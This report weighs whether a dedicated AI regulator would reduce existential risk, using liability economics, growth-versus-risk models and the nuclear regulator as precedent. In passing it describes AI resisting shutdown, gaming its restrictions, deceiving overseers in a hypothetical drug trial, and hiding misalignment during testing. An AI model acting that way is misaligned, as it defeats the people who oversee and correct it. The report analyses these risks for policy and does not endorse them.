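# Would a dedicated regulator for advanced AI reduce existential risk?

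## What a dedicated AI authority would do, and the case for and against it

A dedicated authority for advanced AI would be a public body created by law mainly to regulate the most capable AI systems, with enforceable powers. Legal scholars, researchers and some heads of AI companies have called for regulation of this kind, many of them because they think such systems could cause a disaster from which humanity would never recover. Opponents reply that an authority would slow a useful technology and probably fail to prevent the disaster. A regulator might also affect jobs, privacy or discrimination, but this report considers only whether it would reduce existential risk.

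Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large but recoverable harm, such as an engineered disease that kills a million people. Many AI laws deal with other matters, such as discrimination or privacy. The few aimed at disasters from the most capable systems mostly address catastrophic risk, and some set thresholds in deaths or dollars. Safeguards against extinction have to work the first time, because no courts, voters or officials would be left to learn from a failure, as they could after a catastrophe.

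In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The first is loss of control. Engineers design how a modern AI system learns rather than writing its behaviour directly, and what it learns is hard to inspect. They then give it goals and restrictions, but the restrictions are never quite complete, so a capable system may find a way to satisfy their wording while defeating their purpose. Because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, a system could also come to resist shutdown without being asked to. If it were far better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, they might be unable to stop it. The second is misuse, in which people use AI to commit mass killing or seize power.

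Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio has debated it many times with Yann LeCun, a fellow AI researcher with very different views on some of the issues. Bengio argues that extinction would be bad enough to deserve special attention even if it is improbable, so his case doesn't depend on a particular probability. That is a good reason to have some policy, but it doesn't settle whether the policy should be a regulator.

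### The authority and its powers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the most advanced in existence, or more so, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. There are only a handful of these companies. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples. An authority over them could hold some or all of these powers:

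- demanding information, such as test results, safety plans and reports of accidents;
- making binding rules about how developers train, secure and release models;
- testing models itself, so that it need not rely on the developer's own results;
- licensing, which means that a developer may not train or release a model until the authority permits it (Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*);
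- inspecting offices, records and data centres, including internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release;
- ordering a halt to training or use.

An AI safety institute, a government body that tests models and does research but cannot compel developers, falls short of this definition.

The idea predates the current models. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) sketched a law that would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Its board would publish standards covering issues including the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals and the means of keeping it under human control. A developer seeking certification would hand over the system's complete source code and test results, and the agency's staff would then run their own tests. Scherer also wanted rules for testing before certification,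 which might, for instance, keep an experimental system off networked computers.

Scherer's agency could not ban anything. A developer could sell an uncertified system but would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm the system caused even if the developer had not been careless. For a certified system, victims would have to prove negligence. Scherer chose this approach to avoid stifling innovation, but conceded that if AI truly poses a catastrophic risk, something like the approval process for new drugs might be necessary. This is a large concession, because the penalty for skipping certification is greater liability after an accident, which is a poor deterrent when the accident is large enough.

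Another option is to create no new body and leave AI to the existing regulators of medicine, aviation, finance and other fields. Michael Frank argued for much of this in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He pointed out that existing laws still apply when an algorithm is involved, and that courts can settle the marginal cases. He took extinction seriously and wanted Congress to fill the gaps in the law that bear on it, but he feared rules that would protect today's leading companies from newcomers. But his own evidence about the agencies is discouraging. In February 2019 the president ordered them to draw up plans for regulating AI, and by December 2022 only 5 of the 41 major agencies had done so.

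Even diligent sector regulators would miss some dangers, because they regulate uses of AI. Arbel, Tokson and Lin noted in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that lawmakers increasingly look towards regulating AI as a technology and not only its particular applications, and this seems the right approach for existential risk. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at a company test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and spreads to millions of machines. No patient, passenger or investor is involved when the mistake happens, so no agency has an obvious reason to be watching.

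### The objection

Opponents make two claims. The first is that regulation slows innovation. Companies spend money and time on compliance, which is harder for small firms than for large ones, and the public waits longer for new medicines and cheaper services. There is a separate empirical literature on how large these effects are.

The second claim is that regulation often fails to achieve its purpose. Regulators know less than the companies they oversee. Scherer observed that when a technology is new, the only people able to judge its dangers may be those building it, and private firms will outbid a government agency for them. He added that experts on today's AI may struggle to assess tomorrow's. Regulators can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry instead of the public. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who favour regulation, concede that a single central agency may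 be an easier target for lobbying than courts across fifty states.

Rules also take time. A US federal agency has to prepare an analysis, get approval from a White House office and invite public comment. Scherer warned that by then the product may already have done its harm or become obsolete. Developers can also move, since a large company can put its next data centre in another country. In 2016 Scherer worried that small, scattered teams could build AI with little physical infrastructure, but this applies less at the frontier, where a few companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars between them. Most of these problems are familiar from other fields, and Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* calls them the "policy baggage" of risk regulation.

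The second claim matters more for existential risk. Most people would accept slower innovation if an authority noticeably reduced the chance of extinction. If it didn't reduce that chance at all, even a small slowdown would be for nothing, and a false sense of safety could make things worse.

### Why courts cannot do the job alone

Supporters can accept much of this and still argue that the alternatives are worse. The main alternative is tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. It requires no agency or forecasts, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful.

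Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares liability and regulation on four counts: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it would be sued at all, and what each method costs to run. Liability tends to make good use of knowledge because it leaves decisions about care to the firm, which usually understands its own activity best. It also tends to keep costs down because courts act only if harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when the firm could not pay for all the harm or nobody would sue.

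In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this into mathematics. A firm spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The accident would do harm h. Society is best off when the firm chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) · h

But the firm owns only assets worth y, and the victims sue with probability q. It therefore minimises a different sum,

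x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the assets. Once the harm exceeds the assets, further harm adds nothing to the firm's reasons for care. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to strong evidence of the effect in studies of environmental liability, so it is more than a theoretical curiosity.

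Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a $20 billion precaution would eliminate the danger. Suppose also that the developer has $500 billion in assets and is certain to be sued.

| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss at 1% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $20 billion | $20 billion |
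| Result of taking it | gains $80 billion | loses $15 billion |

The developer skips the precaution, which would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2 trillion in assets. Raising the harm to $100 trillion would change the first column but not the second. If the harm is extinction, q falls to zero because nobody is left to sue, so the developer's expected payment is zero however rich it is.

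Shavell showed that regulation works better than liability when the responsible parties' assets or their chance of being sued is low enough, and that in the extreme case adding liability to regulation brings no benefit. At intermediate levels, the best policy uses both, with a somewhat laxer regulatory standard than would be best without liability. In his numerical example, where accidents do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, liability works better if the parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued. A uniform safety standard works better if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. So his argument gives no reason to stop courts from handling ordinary AI accidents.

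A developer's staff would also die in an extinction, which should make them careful even without courts. But they would be weighing their small share of the world's loss against profits that go largely to them, and Bengio notes that developers under such uncertainty can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time.

A more serious difficulty is that Shavell's regulator knows how much a given amount of care will improve safety, which nobody knows for frontier AI. Shavell's regulator lacks only the ability to tell one firm's risk from another's, so it sets a single standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. If an authority ordered the $20 billion precaution without being sure that it worked, the order would be worth its price only if the chance of success were at least 20%, even before counting the rule's other costs. That threshold is fairly low, but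 some regulators would not meet it.

The argument supports control in advance, which Congress could in principle assign to an existing department. The case for a dedicated body also depends on Scherer's point that expertise comes from working on one problem year after year.

### Weil's alternative

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Gabriel Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages after the worst disasters. He therefore proposes that courts act earlier, when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been far worse. The developer would then owe compensation plus punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked.

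Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits patients by deceit, hiding this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. A court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Dividing that $2 billion among the patients would give each another $20 million. Weil would combine these extra damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising with a model's dangerous capabilities.

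One attraction of the scheme is that a jury would judge the risk after seeing how a system failed, while a regulator has to judge it beforehand with less information. Weil also argues that regulators are good at enforcing known safety practices but poor at making companies look for new ones, which matters in a field where no known practice is sufficient. He thinks no rules short of a global ban on systems above some level of capability could ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable systems.

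Weil acknowledges that his proposal faces considerable legal obstacles. US courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Legislation could change some of this, but liability scholars disagree about whether it should. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), some proposals for catastrophic AI risk would limit or bar punitive damages, whereas Weil would expand them.

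More fundamentally, the scheme depends on warning incidents. Even if a court would make the developer in the table pay the full $100 billion of expected harm after a near miss that the precaution would also have prevented, the precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if it put the chance of such an incident, followed by a successful suit, at 15% or more. The court could raise the award to make up for the rarity of incidents, but it could not take more than the $500 billion the developer owns, and even then the chance would have to be at least 3%. In the comments under his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil grants that the scheme would not work very well if developers expect few warnings, and that it might tempt them to eliminate the small incidents without doing much about the large one. He also concedes that liability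 alone does not stop activity from moving abroad.

Compulsory insurance would not replace a regulator, because a public body would still have to decide which capabilities require cover and stop developers who lack it. The requirement would amount to licensing with the insurer as examiner, since a developer that could not get cover could not deploy its model. The insurer's assets would also limit how much victims could collect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that frontier developers could insure one another, as nuclear operators do, and pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. That would raise the limit but do nothing about extinction, which insurers have no reason to charge for because they would have no claims to pay afterwards.

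*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Ketan Ramakrishnan, defends negligence law as the main basis for AI liability but adds a drawback that no change in liability rules could adequately fix. A company that investigates and discloses the dangers of its own models creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so liability discourages research that everyone else depends on. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to check in advance that developers are doing this research.

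### Five conditions

Existential risk is therefore a gap in what liability covers. The objections above suggest five conditions that an authority would have to meet together to fill it. If it had an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all five about a third of the time. At 70%, it would meet all five about one time in six, which is below the 20% that the $20 billion precaution needed.

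1. The authority must see the danger. It needs access to models and test results, including those of models that a developer uses only internally.
2. It must judge the danger correctly, which takes expert staff and enough independence from the industry to report bad news.
3. It must have the power to act, up to and including an order to stop.
4. It must act in time, before the harm becomes irreversible. For some systems that could mean before release, or during training.
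5. It must reach every developer that matters, wherever that developer is. Partial success counts for something here, since covering four developers out of five still lowers the risk, unless the fifth is the careless one.

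## What regulation costs in innovation, and when the cost is worth paying

An authority could meet all five conditions and still do more harm than good if it held back too much useful innovation. Economists have measured how much other kinds of regulation reduce innovation, and a few have built models to weigh the benefits of AI against the chance that it kills everyone.

### Two measured losses

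French labour law becomes much more burdensome once a company has 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to test whether regulation discourages invention. According to a summary by ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank, they had data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 and measured innovation by patent applications. Any discouragement should be strongest just below the threshold, because an invention that let a firm grow past it would also bring the extra costs. The share of firms that innovate falls sharply there. Firms usually innovate more when demand for their products rises, but those just below the threshold respond much less.

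Aghion and colleagues then fitted a model of the economy to these data. They estimated that the law lowers innovation by about 5.4%, which harms people as much as a 2.2% cut in their consumption would. The law reduces only incremental innovation, and firms that do innovate in a more regulated economy tend to attempt something more radical.

This suggests that regulation need not prevent major breakthroughs, which is only partly good news for AI because a system capable of causing extinction would also be a major breakthrough. An AI law that applied only above a certain amount of computing power would also create a threshold like the French one, and some developers would probably keep their models just below it. Whether that was a loss or a benefit would depend on whether the larger models were safe.

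A much larger estimate comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. App developers had to ask permission before using customers' data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and had to let customers see, correct and erase it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It attributed the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of the market, it estimated that in the long run the law reduces the use of apps and the benefit to consumers by about a third each.

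These figures may be too high. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that the study had no comparison with what would have happened without the law and left out a key variable. Other changes in the Play Store might therefore explain many of the exits.

The privacy law also did some of what its supporters wanted, since NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that apps in Europe became less intrusive. This fits the hypothesis that regulation can redirect innovation as well as reduce it. A developer that must show a model is safe before releasing it has a reason to fund research on how to show that. But app developers already knew how to collect less data, whereas nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. The same pressure on frontier developers could therefore lead to better safety research or only to paperwork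 that doesn't make their systems safer.

Both studies measure the innovation lost to regulation. No study of this kind could measure the benefit of preventing human extinction, because that benefit would be the absence of an event that has never happened. If a regulator did prevent extinction, the data would show only a fall in innovation.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposed that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, say 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to use it. Consumption then rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones assumed that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever.

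The answer depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Jones used a standard formula for the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the second term becomes log c, and utility rises without limit as people get richer. When γ is greater than 1, utility can never exceed ū, even with infinite consumption. Death has a utility of zero.

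It is then worth using AI for a little longer as long as

δ · v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is currently about 6. With growth of 10%, society should therefore refuse to use AI at all if the annual risk is above about 1.7%. Below that it should use AI for a while and then stop, because v rises as people get richer and they have more to lose.

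When the annual risk is 1% and γ is 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, the best choice is to use it for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the best choice is never to start, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures, so these results are useful mainly for showing how much the best choice depends on small differences in the risk.

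Growth and risk enter the model only through the ratio g/δ. Rules are therefore worth having if they reduce risk by a larger proportion than they reduce growth, unless AI would be too dangerous to use even with them. Rules that reduced growth by 5.4%, the French figure, would have to lower an annual risk of 1% to just under 0.95%. Rules that halved growth, matching the fall in new apps after the GDPR, would have to lower the risk by more than half. Both figures measure innovation rather than growth, so they give only a rough idea of how effective a regulator would have to be.

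In a second version of the model, the risk of extinction comes only once, when society adopts AI, and AI may also lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and people live for 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
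| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is hardly better than fast growth. Longer life is much more valuable, because people would lose years of life to extinction, and those years don't become less valuable as people get richer.

Suppose a regulator permanently held growth at 8% instead of 10%. By Jones's formula, with no change in lifespans, the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify this would be about 0.5 percentage points when γ is 2, less than 0.2 points when γ is 3, and up to 8.5 points when γ is close to 1. Much of the dispute over whether safety is worth the lost growth could therefore depend on γ. Jones favours values above 1, partly because a value of 1 or below implies that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

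The model leaves out the possibility that research makes AI safer while society waits. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best choice if it does. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, reported that pausing is best for some parameter values. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse and would accept less risk than the table allows.

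### Learning before adopting

Jones assumes that society knows how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead model a society that learns about the danger over time, while different sectors decide whether to adopt the technology. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. The case for delay depends on some of the harm being irreversible.

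Suppose a new technology would bring $1 trillion a year for ten years unless it has a hidden flaw, and the chance of a flaw is 20%. If it is flawed, adopting it widely would bring no benefits and do $20 trillion of damage. A year of limited testing would reveal whether the flaw exists.

- Adopting at once is worth 0.8 × $10 trillion − 0.2 × $20 trillion, or $4 trillion on average.
- Testing for a year and then adopting only if there is no flaw is worth 0.8 × $9 trillion, or $7.2 trillion.
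- If society could instead withdraw the technology at the first sign of trouble and lose only $1 trillion, adopting at once would be worth $7.8 trillion, and the year of testing would be a mistake.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large and grows with its productivity. Under these conditions, rapid progress in AI is a reason for caution, although people often cite it as a reason not to hold AI back.

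In this model, unregulated firms adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all the damage it causes. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the best policy might combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors. That combination may address misuse in finance or medicine, but like the existing sector regulators, it wouldn't cover an accident inside a developer's own company.

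The argument also requires that limited use reveals the danger before wide use makes it irreversible. Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned AI system may know enough about its situation to hide its misalignment or abilities, and he sees growing evidence that current systems are beginning to have such awareness. If so, a year of testing without incident would be weaker evidence of safety than it is for an ordinary technology. An authority that made developers wait without learning anything would delay innovation without any benefit.

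In another model of regulating potentially harmful technologies, Joshua Gans found that in many scenarios liability after the fact works better than restrictions beforehand. But this can't be true of extinction, for the reason Shavell gave: nobody would be left to sue.

### When sanctions help in a race

Regulation also affects how developers compete. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race between developers for supremacy in a field of AI. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips them and works at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy is more successful.

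When the prize is near and much larger than any income along the way, the results follow from a few lines of algebra. Let B be the prize and W the number of rounds a safe developer needs to reach it. Two safe developers share the prize, so each earns B/2W per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner but may lose everything, so each expects (1−p)sB/2W. Both are better off being safe if

p > 1 − 1/s

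However, an unsafe developer racing against a safe one wins the whole prize and expects (1−p)sB/W, while the safe one gets nothing. Safety spreads only if it pays better on average against both kinds of opponent:

B/2W + 0 > (1−p)sB/W + (1−p)sB/2W

This simplifies to

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If cutting corners makes development 50% faster, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety on their own, so sanctions have no effect. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off if they were all safe, but competition makes them cut corners, so sanctions help. Below 33%, developers as a group are better off cutting corners, so sanctions only remove benefits. As the number of developers in the race grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win, so the upper threshold rises until developers no longer choose safety on their own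 at any level of risk.

If the prize is far away, however, developers care more about their income along the way, and most of them choose safety. Han and colleagues found that developers may even be too cautious, in which case less monitoring would make them better off.

In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, and social welfare is the developers' average payoff, so 33% should not be read as an acceptable risk of extinction. Suppose a disaster also did everyone else harm equal to 100 times what the developers would earn by being safe, and outsiders gained nothing from the extra speed. The level of risk below which sanctions only remove benefits would then fall from 33% to about 0.5%. Benefits to outsiders would raise that level, but the model's case against regulation is much weaker for existential risk than for a failed product.

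The cost to innovation is a better argument against regulating all AI in the same way than against a regulator for advanced AI. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* notes that there are hundreds of AI races, including one to automate digital marketing and another to combine AI with military hardware. An authority restricted to frontier models would at least not regulate the marketing software.

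Later work looked for incentives that do less damage when the regulator has misjudged the risk. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that rewarding safe developers avoids the over-regulation that punishing unsafe ones can cause. A regulator could also punish only developers that break a promise to be safe. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour where sanctions are needed without suppressing innovation elsewhere. But a careless developer could refuse to promise anything, so a government would probably need some way to discourage refusal.

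### Whether delay costs lives

Some opponents argue that slowing AI would itself kill people. In *AI's Future*, a Law & Liberty response to Altman's call for a licensing agency, John McGinnis argued that investors would avoid companies that might not get a licence, which would slow AI. He said this would leave humanity less able to deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and the United States weaker against its adversaries. He also argued that officials would be too cautious, because the public blames them for licensing a product that causes trouble but hardly notices when they turn away a harmless company that would have produced a great innovation. Critics of drug regulation make the same complaint.

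This is a reasonable objection to careless licensing, but McGinnis didn't estimate how much AI would reduce the other dangers or how much licensing would delay it. He doubted that AI poses an existential threat, and thought that any rules against such a threat should wait until it is closer and regulators understand it better. *Radical Optionality* accepts that acting too early can stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, but warns that acting too late may leave no opportunity to act, so it recommends building the government's capacity now. An authority could begin by hiring experts and demanding information, which would slow developers much less than licensing.

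The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most developed version of the argument from delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI that far surpasses human abilities to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when

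(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Jones found something similar when he gave more weight to the distant future. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, this change lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate. A lower death rate would make the population permanently larger, which matters a great deal when the distant future has more weight.

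But these high limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. A regulator that imposes a delay takes the 1,400 years only from people who die while waiting. Bostrom also calculated how long it is worth waiting if safety research lowers the risk each year. When the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months. If research removes half of it each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If waiting doesn't lower the risk, it is best to launch at once, even at a risk of 95%. That last result changes if benefits that come sooner count for more. With a discount rate of 3% a year, it is best never to launch if the risk is 50% and never falls.

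### A year against a percentage point

Suppose an authority delays superintelligence by one year and lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so the delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them. With about 8.3 billion people alive, lowering extinction risk by one point saves 83 million lives in expectation.

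| Who counts | Cost of one year's delay | Benefit of one point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | up to 62 million deaths | 83 million fewer deaths on average |
| Everyone, if humanity could last 1,000 years | 1 year of that future | 10 years of that future |
| Everyone, if humanity could last a billion years | 1 year of that future | 10 million years of that future |

If we count only people now alive, the authority is worth having, but only slightly. The answer is similar if we count years of life instead of deaths. If launching now carried a 10% risk, and success gave every survivor 1,400 more years of life, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points.

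In Bostrom's model, the same delay would have to lower the risk by about 2.2 points, so the authority would fail the test. The difference arises because Bostrom assumes everyone has the same constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year. That rate matches an average of 40 remaining years but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so the assumption overstates how many would die during a short delay, which is the kind a licensing authority would usually impose. The assumption matters less for a delay of several decades.

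Counting future generations changes the answer. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that each second of delay in colonising nearby galaxies could lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Even if humanity would otherwise last just a few more centuries at its present size, the same reduction would be worth more than a year's delay.

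In the 2003 paper Bostrom also accepted that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety. The 2026 paper takes up that narrower view and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström objects strongly, arguing that most people care about what happens after their deaths and would never accept a large risk of extinction for the chance to live for a thousand years. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement the paper doesn't discuss. A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies that real governments use an even narrower standard, since they give little weight to unborn generations and not much to foreigners. That is true, but the way governments behave now is a poor reason for them to ignore extinction.

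### When a delay would backfire

All of these calculations assume that the authority lowers the risk. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail to lower the risk, or could even raise it. Badly designed rules could lead companies to focus on compliance instead of the danger. Development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly when it ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and people would then lose the benefits altogether.

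He thinks a pause would be most useful after developers have built the relevant kind of system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This favours an authority that can hold back a finished model over one that slows all AI research. Such an authority would help less if a system became dangerous during training or internal deployment, before anyone had decided to release it.

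Bostrom says that a rule allowing deployment once a system meets safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, though it could be hard to write the standards precisely enough. He also modelled developers testing a system repeatedly while making it safer. In this model, the best policy was to launch early if the system kept passing and to wait if it kept failing. A fixed waiting period would delay safe systems for as long as dangerous ones.

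## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial nuclear reactor in the United States and can keep a finished reactor from operating until its owner shows that it is safe. People on both sides of the AI debate cite it. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on advanced AI. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an independent AI agency modelled on the NRC. Blake Scholl, the head of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, replied that the NRC had blocked nuclear power.

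Khanna's proposal depends on whether the NRC made reactors safer and whether its methods would work on AI. Scholl's reply depends on how much of nuclear power's decline the NRC caused.

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the industry and ensuring its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, the AEC tried to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth, and by the 1960s a growing number of critics thought its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak.

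The AEC's handling of Fermi 1, a reactor planned for Michigan, was an early example of this conflict. In 1956 its own safety advisers raised concerns about the reactor. The AEC withheld their report from the state's governor and from the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the agency was still reviewing the licence application, and the agency later issued a conditional construction permit.

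By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on 11 October 1974, and the NRC began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. In a letter describing the change, the NRC wrote that Congress had given it "only one mission", safety. An AI regulator inside a department that also promotes the AI industry would face the same conflict between promotion and safety as the AEC.

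### How a reactor gets its licence

To build and run a reactor, a company needs either a construction permit and later an operating licence from the NRC, or a combined licence. The company must supply the evidence, and NRC staff check the design, site and hazards. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts, advises the commissioners. Opponents of the plant can contest the licence at a hearing. Resident inspectors then watch the work on site.

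The NRC can also order changes to a plant it has already licensed. If a change goes beyond what adequate protection of the public requires, the NRC must show that it would make the plant substantially safer and that the improvement justifies the cost.

Congress limited how much a plant's operator must pay for an accident, as NRC's *Governing Legislation* notes. This limit makes control in advance more important, for the reason Shavell gave.

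### Putting a number on "safe enough"

Congress never defined adequate protection, and for about twenty years nobody could calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was. Regulators made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, so that a single failure would not harm the public. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* dates the first method for calculating the risk, now known as probabilistic risk assessment, to a government study of October 1975. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, work out which further failures would make each one serious, and estimate the probability of every step, often from records of valve, pump and generator failures.

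In 1986 the NRC set two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, so the first objective allowed a risk of about 1 in 2 million a year.

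These objectives are awkward to apply to a reactor design, because whether a design meets them depends partly on the site. In 1990 the commissioners therefore endorsed a simpler benchmark: severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. They had tried this figure in 1983 but left it out in 1986. For new designs they also accepted a target that the containment, the airtight steel and concrete building around the reactor, should fail in no more than one core-damage accident in ten.

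Engineers check a design against the benchmark with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Cooling then requires a valve and at least one of two backup generators to work. Each generator fails to start 1% of the time, and the valve sticks 0.01% of the time.

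- Both generators fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
- Cooling fails if both generators fail or the valve sticks, with probability 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002.
- The core therefore suffers damage 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.
- If the containment fails one time in ten, radiation escapes once in a million years.

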